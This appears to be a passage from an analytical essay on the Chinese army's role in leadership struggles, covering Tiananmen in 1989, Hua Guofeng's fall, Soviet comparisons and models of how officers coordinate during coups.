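Other accounts are much less reliable. One declassified US Defense Intelligence Agency cable, collected in *Tiananmen at 25 Years* (Byrne 2014), relays a rumour that several regional commanders had declined to attend a meeting with Yang. Another source told the agency that the 38th Group Army opposed the 27th, which had supposedly led the assault, but this is hard to reconcile with the 38th's own conduct. Fear that units would fight each other was widespread, and one soldier in the 116th Division took extra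 ammunition in case he met the 38th. The internal documents show that no such fighting happened.

In August 1989 a source told the Americans that "reluctance does not mean disobedience", which is perhaps the best short description of the army's response. Officers complained, wrote letters and dawdled, but none is known to have offered his troops to Zhao.

### The night of 3 June

After the first failure, the troops waited within an hour of the city for about ten days while their officers drilled them in Deng's speeches and told them that a small minority wanted to overthrow the Party. The drilling only partly worked. On 31 May General Yang Baibing, Yang Shangkun's half-brother, admitted to other officers that soldiers were "baffled" by how many ordinary people had joined the protests. One unit was still teaching its men that they must not fire first.

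On 2 June, six elders and three Standing Committee members met under Deng and approved a plan to clear the square within two days. Yang Shangkun took the plan to the CMC and the martial law command. At dawn on 3 June the army made one more unarmed attempt. A regiment from Tianjin walked towards the square, but residents turned it back at the second ring road. That evening the martial law command warned on television that nobody was allowed to obstruct military vehicles, according to the Wilson Center's *Television News in Beijing at 7 o'clock in the Evening, June 3* (1989).

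According to Wu Renhua, the leaders approved live fire between about 9.30 and 10 p.m. Commanders passed the permission down by word of mouth. It did not specify whether soldiers should shoot into the air or at people, and it probably never reached some units. But every unit understood that it had to take the square by early morning "at any cost".

The troops also had little equipment besides rifles and armoured vehicles. An armed police report afterwards complained about the lack of tear gas, shields and helmets. China had started a two-year programme to train riot police only that year, so the leaders sent in soldiers who had no experience of crowd control.

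Nobody knows how many people died. The main estimates are:

| Deaths | What the figure covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | All deaths, including 36 students and 23 soldiers or armed police | The Party's count, as Wortzel reports it |
| About 300 | All deaths, many of them soldiers | A government estimate, as Jacobs and Buckley report it |
| Hundreds to more than 1,000 | Civilians whom troops shot or crushed | The range of estimates in Jacobs and Buckley |
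| About 2,600 | Total deaths, with no breakdown | A doctor with Red Cross links, speaking to the US Embassy on 4 June |
| 2,700 | Deaths in Beijing | The Swiss ambassador, whom the writer Louisa Lim quotes |

The two official figures differ, and both come from the people who ordered the operation. The doctor gave his number while hospitals were still taking in the wounded, so his count can't have been complete. A later check of hospital records might not settle the number either. A doctor at one central hospital told a US source that security officers had been cremating bodies before anyone identified them, and that her colleagues refused to hand over more.

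### From Zhao to Jiang

By the time the shooting started, Zhao had been out of power for two weeks. He spoke to the students in the square on 19 May and took no further part in running the Party. On 24 May, Yang Shangkun told an enlarged meeting of the CMC that the root of the unrest lay inside the Party, and described Zhao's part in it, according to a chronology in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Student demonstrations and internal political situation* (1989). Two days later the Central Advisory Commission, the elders' body chaired by Chen Yun, backed Li and Yang, according to a record by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. When Deng reappeared in public on 9 June to receive the commanders of the martial law troops, Zhao and Hu Qili were not among the leaders with him.

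In late June the Central Committee formally replaced Zhao with Jiang Zemin, the Party chief of Shanghai, whom Deng and the other elders had chosen. Jiang had no military career. In July the legislature's standing committee also removed Zhao as vice chairman of the state CMC, on a motion from Deng, the commission's chairman, according to Beijing Review (1989).

Deng kept the CMC chair for another five months. In November, a Central Committee meeting made Jiang chair of the Party's CMC, so the new general secretary also led the army. US military intelligence analysts thought the promotion was meant to steady the leadership, but they were not sure the arrangement would last. They described the setting as a "hostile political environment" and pointed to officials who were openly worried about poor compliance with Party decisions. Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing had the contacts in the army that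 Jiang lacked.

### Deng's instrument, at least while Deng was alive

The claim that the army played "a decisive role" in 1989 is right about the clearing of the square but much less convincing about the succession. Residents had stopped the first troops, and unarmed soldiers had also failed, so the leaders could not clear the square by force without soldiers willing to shoot. But Zhao had already lost the argument in Deng's home on 17 May, and he did not return to power when the army got stuck three days later.

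Officers also had no rival to Deng to support, because Zhao was the only plausible one and he had accepted Deng's decision. A CIA assessment that August found that some officers suspected hardliners of plotting a coup against Zhao, so some were already thinking about a contest for power. But an officer who wanted to help Zhao would have had to act without being asked and against Deng, the CMC chairman. Deng was also a revolutionary veteran whom soldiers saw as their natural leader. The army was his instrument in the sense that he made the choice.

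The officers may well still have had a veto, even if they could not pick a leader. If many commanders had followed Xu's example together, Deng might have had to retreat, which would have reopened the leadership question. Torigian thinks the greatest danger to the leaders was that the Party might lose control of the National People's Congress. Many in the Party hoped the Congress would hold an emergency session and find a peaceful way out, and its chairman, Wan Li, cut short a visit to the United States in late May. The officers never used their veto collectively, and the leaders made it harder for them to do so. Generals may have received their orders one at a time to stop them from sharing doubts, and according to Zhang Gang, Deng's side disconnected many of the secure telephones that senior officials used to talk to each other.

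All of this depended on having one undisputed chairman. In early June a foreign official wrongly told US intelligence that Deng had died. If he had died in mid-May, Zhao, as first vice chairman, would have been the most senior member of the CMC, and he opposed martial law. Yang Shangkun, backed by the elders, would have been giving orders to troops. A commander like Xu would then have had two superiors who wanted opposite things, and would have had to choose which one to obey.

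This is conjecture, but some officers seem to have been thinking already about whose orders counted. On 24 May Yang said that some in the military believed an order needed the signatures of Deng, Zhao and Yang to be legitimate. That objection mattered little while Deng was alive, but it could have stopped the deployment if his post had been vacant, because Zhao would not have signed. In November 1989 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Losses in Tiananmen Square* reported that the high command had hesitated over orders from anyone but the Central Committee, and that some commanders had refused orders from retired elders. The article calls for caution because it also repeated a report that the defence minister had been arrested, though he stayed in office until 1993.

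If the chairmanship had been disputed, dealing with Xu would also have been hard. Yang could remove him overnight because nobody else claimed the right to reinstate him. If Zhao had contested the dismissal, the 38th might have had two commanders, or none that its officers trusted. The elders would probably still have had the advantage, because so many generals owed them their careers. China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium* quotes Deng as saying in June 1989 that the greatest advantage was having so many veterans alive who supported firm action.

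### The lessons Party leaders drew

The struggle over the army continued after the square was cleared. John Culver, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, describes it in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* (2026). The Yang brothers tried to purge or sideline generals who had opposed the intervention, while Deng's camp came to include elders and officers who had also opposed it. Between June 1989 and mid-1992, six of the seven military region commanders lost their posts and the CMC shrank from ten members to four. The struggle ended only when the Yangs lost their military positions in 1992. Many of the senior officers who prevailed belonged to the factions that had resisted using the army in 1989.

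Culver thinks this history helps explain why Xi Jinping is purging the army. In his view, Party leaders learned in 1989 that a split among politicians can spread to the army, and that commanders with their own networks may resist orders when obedience matters most. He argues that the problem grew worse after 2002, as the army became more corrupt and more independent of the Party. He expects the purges to hurt readiness for a few years, but he thinks that in another Tiananmen, Party leaders would not face the opposition from the military that they faced in 1989.

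In an internal speech to the Beijing Military Region, Xi said that "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy" in 1989, and concluded that the Party must never relax its grip on the army. His claim about the soldiers is hard to reconcile with the evidence about Xu Qinxian, the 116th Division and the soldiers who gave away their weapons. Xi still presents the aftermath as a success. At a ceremony for Jiang's centenary in August 2026, he praised Jiang's part in restoring order, according to The Week's *Xi Jinping uses Jiang Zemin tribute to send stern warning* (2026).

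The Party also enlarged the armed police and built riot units so that it would not need to call in the army first. If it did call in the army, the troops would be less certain to obey than Culver suggests. Torigian points out that Xi lacks the revolutionary prestige that made generals defer to Deng, and even Deng's troops failed twice before they took the square.

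## What do China's other leadership struggles show?

The events of 1976 and 1989 can't show how often soldiers matter in Chinese successions, though people who think the army decides them usually cite those two years. Both years come to mind because soldiers took part. If power also changed hands several times while the troops stayed in barracks, those cases have to count too.

In *Succeeding Xi Jinping*, Nan Li (2021) doubts that the army will decide who follows Xi, but calls military involvement the "ultimate benchmark" of a succession crisis. By that standard, every succession crisis involves the army by definition, and a leader's fall without any troop movement does not count as one. It makes more sense to start with the struggles and handovers and then ask what the army did in each.

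### Two struggles under Mao

In January 1967 Mao ordered the army into the Cultural Revolution to support "the left", so commanders had to work out which of the rival mass organisations in their area he meant. Many preferred the more conservative ones. In Wuhan the regional commander, Chen Zaidao, backed a workers' coalition called the Million Heroes, and in July two envoys from Beijing told him he had chosen the wrong side. On 20 July soldiers and Million Heroes members seized one of the envoys, Wang Li, and beat him. Mao, who was staying in the city, flew to Shanghai. This was probably the nearest any regional commander's troops came to mutiny in those years, but Chen had no rival leader to put in Mao's place. Beijing sent loyal troops and summoned Chen to the capital. He went, and lost his command. At the end of August Mao purged Wang Li as well, because he now wanted the radicals to stop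 attacking the army.

Lin Biao had a stronger position than any other Chinese soldier since 1949. He was defence minister, vice chairman of the CMC and, under the Party charter of 1969, Mao's successor. In September 1971 he fled China by plane with his wife and son, and the plane crashed in Mongolia, killing everyone on board. The official account is that he had plotted to kill Mao and seize power. In Engelsberg Ideas' *China's century of purges* (2026), the political scientist Clark Aoqi Wu argues that much of this account was invented later to justify a purge. He cites the historian Gao Hua, who concluded that Lin could not move even a company of soldiers without Mao's approval. After the crash, Mao removed the heads of the general staff, the air force and the navy, and no unit rose in Lin's defence. Historians still argue about whether Lin planned a coup, but either way his rank gave him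 no troops to use against Mao.

### How Hua Guofeng lost to Deng

Hua Guofeng's fall is harder to explain. After October 1976 he was premier and chaired both the Party and the CMC, and his ally Wang Dongxing still commanded the guards who had arrested the Gang of Four. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had dismissed that April, returned to work only in July 1977. By the end of June 1981 Hua had lost all three posts without anyone using troops. Deng now chaired the CMC, and his ally Hu Yaobang chaired the Party.

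Torigian rejects the traditional explanation that Deng prevailed over Hua because he had better policies. In that account, Hua was a dogmatist who stood by the "two whatevers", a promise in a February 1977 editorial to uphold whatever Mao had decided and follow whatever he had instructed. But Hua told the Politburo in January 1977 that Deng's return was a matter of time, and he backed economic opening and the rehabilitation of purged officials. Wemheuer (2024), reviewing Torigian's book, is not fully convinced, because Deng's market reforms of the 1980s went far beyond Hua's 1977 programme and Deng had reason to hide his plans during the struggle. If Deng did hide them, though, they can hardly explain why people supported him at the time.

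Nan Li concludes that the army played a minimal role in Hua Guofeng's removal. Hua's colleagues criticised him for "serious mistakes" and settled the matter through debate within the leadership. Neither his position as chair of the Central Military Commission nor Wang Dongxing's guards gave him any advantage. He was treated more leniently than the Gang of Four, remaining a Party vice chairman for over a year and sitting on the Central Committee until 2002.

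Torigian agrees that no troops moved, but he thinks the army mattered a great deal. He points first to Deng's standing among soldiers. In the civil war, Deng had led the committee that directed two field armies in the Huaihai campaign, one of the decisive victories over the Nationalists. Hua had no comparable military record. On 1 August 1977, at a celebration of the army's founding, a giant portrait of Deng appeared on the stage and the whole audience stood to applaud. The Party leadership issued a notice calling this a serious political incident, and staff officers made fun of it.

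Deng's prestige is hard to separate from his formal power, because he also held useful posts, including chief of the general staff. Ye Jianying, who ran the CMC's daily affairs, let documents meant for the commission go to Deng first. Hua held the highest military office as CMC chairman but spent little time on military business apart from the nuclear weapons programme, so Deng did much of the chairman's work.

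Hua and Deng first quarrelled over the army after a destroyer exploded in Zhanjiang harbour in March 1978, killing 134 people. Deng criticised the navy's political commissar, Su Zhenhua. According to the official biography of Luo Ruiqing, a senior general, Su complained to Hua, who promised to inspect the fleet. Su then prepared 120 ships and 80 aircraft for the visit without telling Deng's general staff, but Luo and Deng stopped him. A Party document that justified Hua's removal in 1981 repeats this account. Hua told Su's wife in 1998 that Su had never complained to him and that he had skipped the visit only because he lacked time. He added that a CMC chairman had every right to inspect the navy. The accounts hostile to Hua come from Deng's side, so their details are doubtful, but even they show that Deng's side treated an inspection by the army's formal chairman as an intrusion.

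Deng then used the army in an argument about ideology. In May 1978 a newspaper article argued that practice was the only test of truth, which implied that Mao's decisions could be wrong. Wang Dongxing, who oversaw propaganda, tried to stop the discussion. Deng encouraged it in a speech to the army's political officers on 2 June, and the army's newspaper published a follow-up article that its author believed no civilian outlet would dare to print. This support helped Deng, but it depended on editors and political officers and involved no troops.

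That winter, at a work conference followed by the Central Committee's Third Plenum, veteran officials turned the discussion to unsettled cases from the Cultural Revolution and attacked Wang. Teiwes denies that Deng used the occasion against Hua, drawing on Warren Sun's chronology of Hua's career. Deng and Hua had planned the meeting together, and when the criticism got out of hand, Deng tried to limit it. Teiwes dates the start of Deng's "quiet purge" of Hua to late 1979. The historian Han Gang, whom Torigian follows, thinks Deng had become suspicious of Hua by spring 1978, after the navy affair and other disputes over the army. Both could be right, since Deng may have distrusted Hua for a year before he acted.

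In February 1979 Deng led the decision to attack Vietnam, which showed that he could send the army to war. While Hua was in western Europe for a month from 12 October, Deng and several marshals discussed new commanders for the military regions, and the CMC set up a new working body whose members included many of Deng's old associates. Some commanders objected, and Deng paused the changes on 4 November, but most went through early in 1980. That February the Central Committee removed Wang Dongxing and three other Politburo members who had risen or kept their posts during the Cultural Revolution.

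Hua had one more chance to use force. Two sources whom Torigian considers highly credible told him that in early June 1980 Ye asked Hua whether they should "do another smashing of the Gang of Four", this time against Deng. Hua declined. He later said he had resigned because another struggle within the Party would have made ordinary people suffer.

If this story is true, it partly undercuts both explanations. A marshal is unlikely to have made the offer if the army had been irrelevant, so "minimal role" is too strong unless it refers only to troops. But if Ye thought a coup against Deng was possible, Deng may not have fully controlled the army. Younger officers were far from united behind him. At a training course for 200 officers in the Nanjing region in 1979, some questioned the new policies, and Hua still had admirers among men promoted during the Cultural Revolution.

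Li's point about the guards is also weaker than it looks. In December 1978 Wang lost control of the Party's General Office, the basis of his power over the guards, so by 1980 Hua could not have repeated the arrests of 1976 in the same way. Torigian thinks Hua would almost certainly have lost a fight. He is probably right, but nobody can check this because Hua never fought. Hua gave way without the officers choosing between him and Deng. Deng's standing with them made resistance look dangerous, and Hua was reluctant to split the Party.

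### From the Yang brothers to Xi

In October 1992 Deng removed the Yang brothers from their military posts. They had helped him carry out the 1989 crackdown, and in the spring of 1992 Yang Baibing had publicly promised that the army would protect Deng's economic reforms. But according to the Engelsberg Ideas essay, Deng feared that the brothers were building a base in the army that would threaten Jiang Zemin. Yang Baibing received a Politburo seat at that month's Party congress, so Deng apparently cared less about Yang's rank in the Party than about his control over officers. Although Deng no longer held any formal post, no unit resisted.

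Jiang's decision to keep the CMC chair after 2002 looked riskier on paper, because Hu Jintao, the new Party leader, was only a vice chairman of the commission. If the two had given conflicting orders, the rules would have favoured Jiang as chairman, while the principle that the Party commands the gun would have favoured Hu. No such conflict is known, and Jiang gave up the chair in September 2004. The episode therefore shows that officers can work under a split command while the leaders cooperate, but not whom they would obey if the leaders fell out.

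Hu handed both posts to Xi Jinping in November 2012. Xi had served in the army only from 1979 to 1982, and he had few loyal followers among its officers. Nan Li cites as evidence Fang Fenghui and Zhang Yang, who became heads of the general staff and the political department in 2012 and were both under investigation for corruption by the end of 2017. Li reasons that Xi would not have left them there for five years if he had had a network he could trust. Xi still took command without visible trouble, so his new posts must have given him a good deal of authority before he could build a following.

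| Case | Formal post-holders | Force used | Who ordered it | Outcome | Role of the army |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, 1967 | Mao chaired the Party and CMC; Chen Zaidao commanded the region | Soldiers helped seize an envoy; Beijing sent troops | No known order for the seizure; Mao's leadership sent the troops | Chen lost his command | Local defiance, then instrument |
| Lin Biao, 1971 | Mao chaired the Party and CMC; Lin was CMC vice chairman and named successor | None, apart from an alleged plot | Nobody | Lin died; Mao purged the high command | Bystander |
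| Gang of Four, 1976 | Hua was first vice chairman of the Party; the CMC chair was vacant | Guards made the arrests; garrison troops helped seize the media | Hua, with Ye and Wang Dongxing | Hua chaired the Party and CMC | Mainly instrument |
| Hua's fall, 1978–81 | Hua chaired the Party and CMC; Deng was a vice chairman of both | None | Nobody | Deng chaired the CMC and Hu Yaobang the Party | Bystander, but Deng's standing in it deterred resistance |
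| Tiananmen, 1989 | Zhao led the Party; Deng chaired the CMC | About 200,000 troops; some fired on crowds | Deng | Jiang replaced Zhao | Instrument |
| Yang brothers, 1992 | Jiang led the Party and CMC; Yang Shangkun was CMC vice chairman | None | Nobody | The Yangs lost their military posts | Bystander |
| Jiang to Hu, 2002–04 | Hu led the Party; Jiang chaired the CMC | None | Nobody | Hu took the CMC chair in 2004 | Bystander |
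| Hu to Xi, 2012 | Hu led the Party and CMC | None | Nobody | Xi took both posts | Bystander |

Nobody used force in five of the eight cases. In the other three, the orders to use it came from politicians, except when soldiers helped seize Wang Li. But these cases are a weaker guide to a future struggle than they seem. Mao or Deng won five of them, and most officers would not have dared to oppose either man. In the two most recent cases, the leaders agreed on a handover. In every open fight for China's leadership so far, at least one veteran of the revolution had enough influence to decide the outcome.

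### Do the Party's rules matter?

Torigian tests two explanations of how leaders win power in regimes like China's. In the first, rivals compete for the support of a defined group of officials by offering them policies or patronage, and the army and police simply enforce the result. In the second, which he favours, personal prestige and damaging information about rivals matter more than policy. Rivals also fight over which Party body decides, and the army and police have some freedom to choose which decisions to obey. He argues that the struggle becomes a "knife fight with weird rules" because the rules are vague and no independent body enforces them.

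Hua's fall provides good evidence on the use of damaging information. His allies controlled committees that held files on purged officials, and Luo Ruiqing called the committees "a ticking time bomb". In early 1980 the veteran leader Chen Yun received a photograph of Hua and three others with the Gang of Four beside Mao's body. It made Hua look close to the Gang, although by his own account he was already planning their arrest when it was taken. Chen later said the picture was useful for convincing people that Hua was not a good person.

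There is also evidence that Deng's side manipulated who decided. In autumn 1980 more than 4,000 senior officials discussed a draft history of the Party. The leadership had agreed to include a section criticising Hua only if the officials thought it necessary, but Deng Liqun, one of the history's drafters, let them know beforehand what answer he expected. Torigian's claim about armed men is harder to confirm from this case, because Hua and Deng never gave the army conflicting orders.

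Shih accepts much of this but thinks Torigian dismisses institutions too readily. The struggles after Mao and Stalin involved only a handful of people at the top of the Party, and no junior official from a distant county challenged them. Generals who commanded hundreds of thousands of soldiers, such as Chen Xilian in China, never tried to become leader, because they had accepted the principle that the Party controls the gun. Shih adds that rules can gain force through repeated use, even if nobody outside the Party enforces them.

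Shih and Torigian disagree partly because they address different questions. Shih's argument explains well who gets to compete for the leadership, while Torigian's better explains who then wins. Torigian grants that rules have some effect, because losers rarely leave the Party and winners try to make their victories look legal. Hua's refusal to fight and Xi's easy succession in 2012 both fit Shih's view.

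Torigian argued in January 2017 that Xi would probably face no real constraints if he chose to stay in power without naming a successor, as Mary Elise Sarotte recalls in Engelsberg Ideas' *Stalin, Mao and turbulent transitions in authoritarian regimes*. Xi did stay, which supports Torigian's argument. The custom of handing over after two terms had guided one orderly transfer, but it was too weak to stop a leader who wanted to ignore it.

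### Has a Leninist army ever seized power?

Nan Li also claims that there has never been a blatant military coup in a Leninist regime, such as China or the Soviet Union, where a single, centralised Communist party controls the state and the army. The arrest of Lavrenty Beria in June 1953, three months after Stalin's death, was hardly the army's own coup, because the soldiers were acting for other Soviet leaders. Beria ran the security police, including the Kremlin's guards, so his colleagues in the top leadership used army officers under Marshal Georgy Zhukov, then deputy defence minister, to seize him at a meeting. Soldiers also acted for some leaders against others when the Gang of Four were arrested, but Hua, unlike Beria's enemies, had the guards on his side.

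The defeat of the "Anti-Party Group" in June 1957, the precedent that worried Hua's allies in 1976, is a harder case for Li. Zhukov, the defence minister, refused to accept the majority's decision in the Presidium, as the Soviet Politburo was then called, then flew in the Central Committee's members and saved Khrushchev. At the Central Committee's meeting he accused two of Khrushchev's opponents, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, of approving the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin. Torigian says in *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), a Democracy Paradox interview about his book, that Khrushchev gave Zhukov documents from the KGB, the political police.

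Zhukov comes closer to being an arbiter than any Chinese general in the table. If he had accepted the majority's decision, Khrushchev might have fallen. But he was also a politician with a place in the Presidium, and the Central Committee still had to vote. He gained little from his victory, because Khrushchev forced him out of office that October.

A general, Wojciech Jaruzelski, did rule Poland. He was already prime minister and defence minister when the Central Committee made him Party leader in October 1981. On 13 December he declared martial law to crush Solidarity, an independent trade union with millions of members, and a council of officers took charge of the country. He did not need to overthrow the Party because he led it, and he remained its leader until 1989. Poland therefore fits Li's claim only in a narrow sense. It also shows that the army can take over much of the government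 without a coup if the Party is weak enough to put a general in charge.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 comes closest to a clear exception. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, joined the head of the KGB and other senior officials in detaining President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and sent tanks into Moscow. Civilians were among the leaders, so it was not purely a military coup. It collapsed within three days, after officers, including some from the KGB's special forces, balked at storming the Russian parliament building. Some Chinese officers had also held back from using force on a crowd in 1989, but the Soviet officers' restraint benefited a rival authority, Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, who was inside the building.

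Li's claim holds in these cases mainly because "blatant" excludes so much. Torigian states it more carefully in the abstract of his 2016 thesis: armies and secret police in such regimes never blatantly use force against united civilian leaders. The civilians were already divided when soldiers acted in 1953, 1957 and 1991, as they were in Beijing in 1976. The historical record is therefore good evidence that generals will not move against a united leadership, but much weaker evidence that they will hold back if the leadership splits.

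## Why do officers obey, refuse or wait?

A general who receives an order during a leadership contest can obey it, refuse it or find a reason to delay. In 1989 most officers obeyed, Xu Qinxian refused, and at least one division commander stalled. Researchers explain the Chinese army's usual obedience in several ways, which lead to different predictions about what officers would do if the leaders split.

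### Why officers usually obey

The most familiar explanation for why officers obey is that the Party controls them through commissars, Party committees and discipline inspectors. This explains well why generals rarely act alone, but it explains less well how officers would behave in a succession contest, when the commissars and inspectors would have to pick a side too.

Politicians and generals also need each other. Swaine (1992), in *The Military and Political Succession in China*, described a political system that fused Party and army, and thought it virtually impossible to assess the succession after Deng without studying the army's part in elite politics. Deng had fought beside many of the men who became his generals, so they had personal reasons to back him. Officers also have interests as a group. Wuthnow, in *Stabilizing the Boat*, argues that Xi got the PLA through a disruptive reorganisation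 partly by catering to senior officers and influential groups within the army. Officers who obey for these reasons are loyal to a patron or to the benefits he provides, and would not automatically transfer that loyalty to his successor.

A third explanation is that officers have come to see themselves as professionals whose job is to fight foreign enemies. *The PLA Puzzle in Chinese Politics* (Mattis, 2015) describes an army that Mao and Deng often used as a political instrument and that later became more professional, offering technical expertise. How far this change has gone is still disputed. According to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026), some analysts think the PLA's overriding purpose is still to be the last defence of Party rule. Professional norms would not settle a contest in any case, because an officer who wants to stay out of politics might refuse both claimants,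 or might obey whoever seems to hold the chair and regard that as staying out.

Political scientists also write about a "guardianship dilemma", in which an army strong enough to protect the state can threaten it. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) uses a model to argue that the usual reasoning about this problem is flawed. In the model, officers who overthrow a government must then defeat the enemy that the army was supposed to hold off, so a stronger enemy gives them more reason to stay loyal. By this logic, a military confrontation over Taiwan would make Chinese generals less willing to turn on their leaders.

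### Backing the expected winner

*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines what officers expect one another to do in a coup. It covers coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and draws on hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. Earlier writers had treated a coup either as a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or as an election among officers, won by the more popular side. Singh treats it as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

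Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose (Orbach, 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). They thought about their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, wanted to avoid shooting at fellow soldiers, and chose the side that seemed more likely to win. Coup leaders therefore try to convince every officer that the rest of the army has already joined. Singh calls this bluff "making a fact" because it becomes true if enough officers believe it (Australian Outlook).

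In Singh's interpretation of the failed Soviet coup of 1991, the men who detained Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side spread the idea that officers and soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The coup's leaders became almost certain that their own troops would disobey, and they called off the attack on the parliament building.

A small model shows how this works. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for China. Suppose claimant A asks a commander for support. If the commander joins and A wins, he gains W, perhaps a promotion. If he joins and A fails, he loses L, perhaps his freedom. If he waits, he gets 0. Let p be his estimate of A's chance of success. On average, joining is worth

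pW − (1 − p)L,

which is greater than 0 only if p exceeds L/(W + L). With W = 1 and L = 4, he joins only if he thinks A has more than an 80% chance. If the penalty falls to L = 2, the threshold drops to about 67%.

He could also join the rival, B. If either A or B must win, and joining B carries the same gain and risk as joining A, the commander with L = 4 joins B only when he puts A's chance of winning below 20%. He waits if his estimate is between 20% and 80%. Heavy penalties can therefore keep troops in barracks even when their commander has a fairly clear idea of who will win.

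A commander's estimate depends on what he expects the other commanders to do. Suppose A needs six of the ten commanders in and around Beijing. Each commander thinks the other nine will decide independently, each with the same probability of joining A. If one commander joins, A needs five of the other nine.

| Chance that each colleague joins A | A's chance of success if this commander joins | Does he join with L = 4? | Does he join with L = 2? |
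|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | No | No |
| 60% | 73% | No | Yes |
| 70% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

If each of the ten commanders sees a 60% chance that any given colleague will join, each thinks A would probably succeed with his help. But if L = 4, none of them joins and A fails. With the same L, all ten join if each raises his estimate to 70%.

A private phone call can't easily cause a shift like that. It may convince one commander that A is serious, but he doesn't know whether the other nine received the same call. If A appears on national television, the commander learns that A controls the station and that the other commanders are probably watching too. He can then expect them to revise their estimates when he revises his.

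Singh applied this reasoning to Venezuela in April 2019, when the opposition leader Juan Guaidó used a dawn Twitter video to call on the army to rise against President Nicolás Maduro. In an interview that Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019) quotes, Singh said a commander who saw the video could not tell how many other officers had seen it. Following Guaidó's account would also have marked an officer as a traitor. The soldiers standing behind Guaidó were of low rank, so their presence was little evidence of where the high command stood. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, Singh said Maduro also handled it badly, because he waited about 12 hours to appear on television.

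An announced Politburo vote could influence Chinese officers in the same way. It might even work better than a general's speech, because officers have learned throughout their careers that the Party chooses the leader. A secret vote would have much less effect, since a commander would not know which of his colleagues had heard about it.

Party leaders have also tried to keep their opponents from learning how many others shared their opposition, by seizing the radio stations in 1976 and reportedly cutting off secure telephones in 1989.

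### What the model leaves out

Unlike the ten commanders in the example, real commanders are not interchangeable. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models an officer's weight in a coup as the product of his arms, his command and his proximity, and gives no value to numbers alone. That fits 1976, when Wang Dongxing's few dozen guards mattered more than the troops of a distant military region. Singh also finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often than coups led by junior ones, partly because senior officers have more influence over what others hear. A might need fewer commanders if AI systems did some of their work.

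Waiting may also be risky. Capozza argues that when the winners purge the losers, undecided officers join a side early to protect themselves. In the illustrative model, suppose a commander who waits loses 1 whoever wins, because the new leader no longer trusts him. With W = 1 and L = 4, he now joins A if he thinks A's chance of winning is above 60%, and B if he thinks it is below 40%. The range in which he waits shrinks from 60 percentage points to 20. A reputation for revenge can therefore help a claimant, though Capozza adds that officers have little reason to join a claimant they fear too much.

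The model also leaves out what officers believe in. Orbach gives two cases in which beliefs mattered. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, the conspirators assured other officers that the whole army was with them, but even their supporters began to desert once Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. Both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow anyone else while he lived. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. Some senior generals sympathised with them until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt.

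These cases fit Singh's account better than Orbach suggests. Goebbels's broadcast and the emperor's order signalled to officers what their colleagues would do. But these signals worked only because officers already regarded Hitler or the emperor as the final authority, so their beliefs helped determine which signals mattered. In China, the Party's claim to command the army might make a Politburo announcement decisive, provided there was no competing announcement.

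The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises the problem that coup plotters can control the message and still fail. In a 1967 attempt in Ghana that Singh uses as evidence, they did so until mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. The plotters in Turkey in 2016 took over state television, CNN Turk and a newspaper, but lost after President Recep Tayyip Erdogan reached the public through an aide's telephone and crowds surrounded the tanks. A broadcast is much less convincing when the other side can answer it. Chinese censors could make an answer harder to hear, but they too would need to know whose orders to follow.

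Past failed coups also affect what officers expect of each other. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), officers know that a regime is fairly strong once it has survived a coup attempt. Each may then hold back because he expects the others to, however unhappy they all become. A new leader has no record of surviving coup attempts, which may be one reason the months after Xi's death would be more dangerous than his years in power.

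Singh's detailed evidence also comes from outside China. Of the eight cases he studied in detail, seven are Ghanaian and the other is the Soviet coup. His theory is most useful for explaining why Chinese officers might all move together or not move at all, but it can't be used to estimate how likely either outcome is.

### Nan Li's case for a quiet army

Li argued in 2021 that the army would probably play a minimal role in choosing Xi's successor. He thinks two conditions brought soldiers into politics under Mao and Deng, and that neither holds today. The first was that both leaders had deep personal networks in the army and relied on them in a crisis. The second was that failures of civilian government had badly divided the leadership, which gave the top leader a reason to call on the troops.

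Mao and Deng spent much of their careers in the army, while Jiang and Hu never served in it and Xi served for only three years. Officials now rise either as civilians or as soldiers and rarely cross over. According to Li, leaders since Deng have therefore built their networks among civilians they knew from Shanghai, the Communist Youth League or Zhejiang province. They have approved promotions and larger budgets for the army, but Li regards this as part of the chairman's normal duties, because military professionals propose most of the candidates. He also thinks civilian leaders avoid relying on the army in their own struggles. Doing so would show that they had failed to govern and could leave them with a politically ambitious high command, as they had learned from Lin Biao and the Yang brothers.

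Li argues that economic growth, poverty reduction and tighter social control make an upheaval less likely. He is not very worried by the end of presidential term limits, because the presidency is largely ceremonial and the two-term custom for the more powerful posts was never a firm rule. Long rule can turn out badly, as it did under Mao, but he cites Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore as a success and Leonid Brezhnev's Soviet Union as merely stagnant. If Xi died suddenly, the successor should come from the Standing Committee according to its ranking, with the Central Committee's approval. If a policy failure turned Xi's colleagues against him, they could settle the matter by debate, as party leaders did with Hua Guofeng.

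He also made forecasts:

| Forecast in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Xi may take a third term, until 2027 | He did |
| Xi would designate a successor by 2022 | He did not |
| The successor may become a CMC vice chairman in 2024 | No civilian received the post |
| The successor would take over in 2027, perhaps with Xi staying on as CMC chairman for a time | Not yet due |

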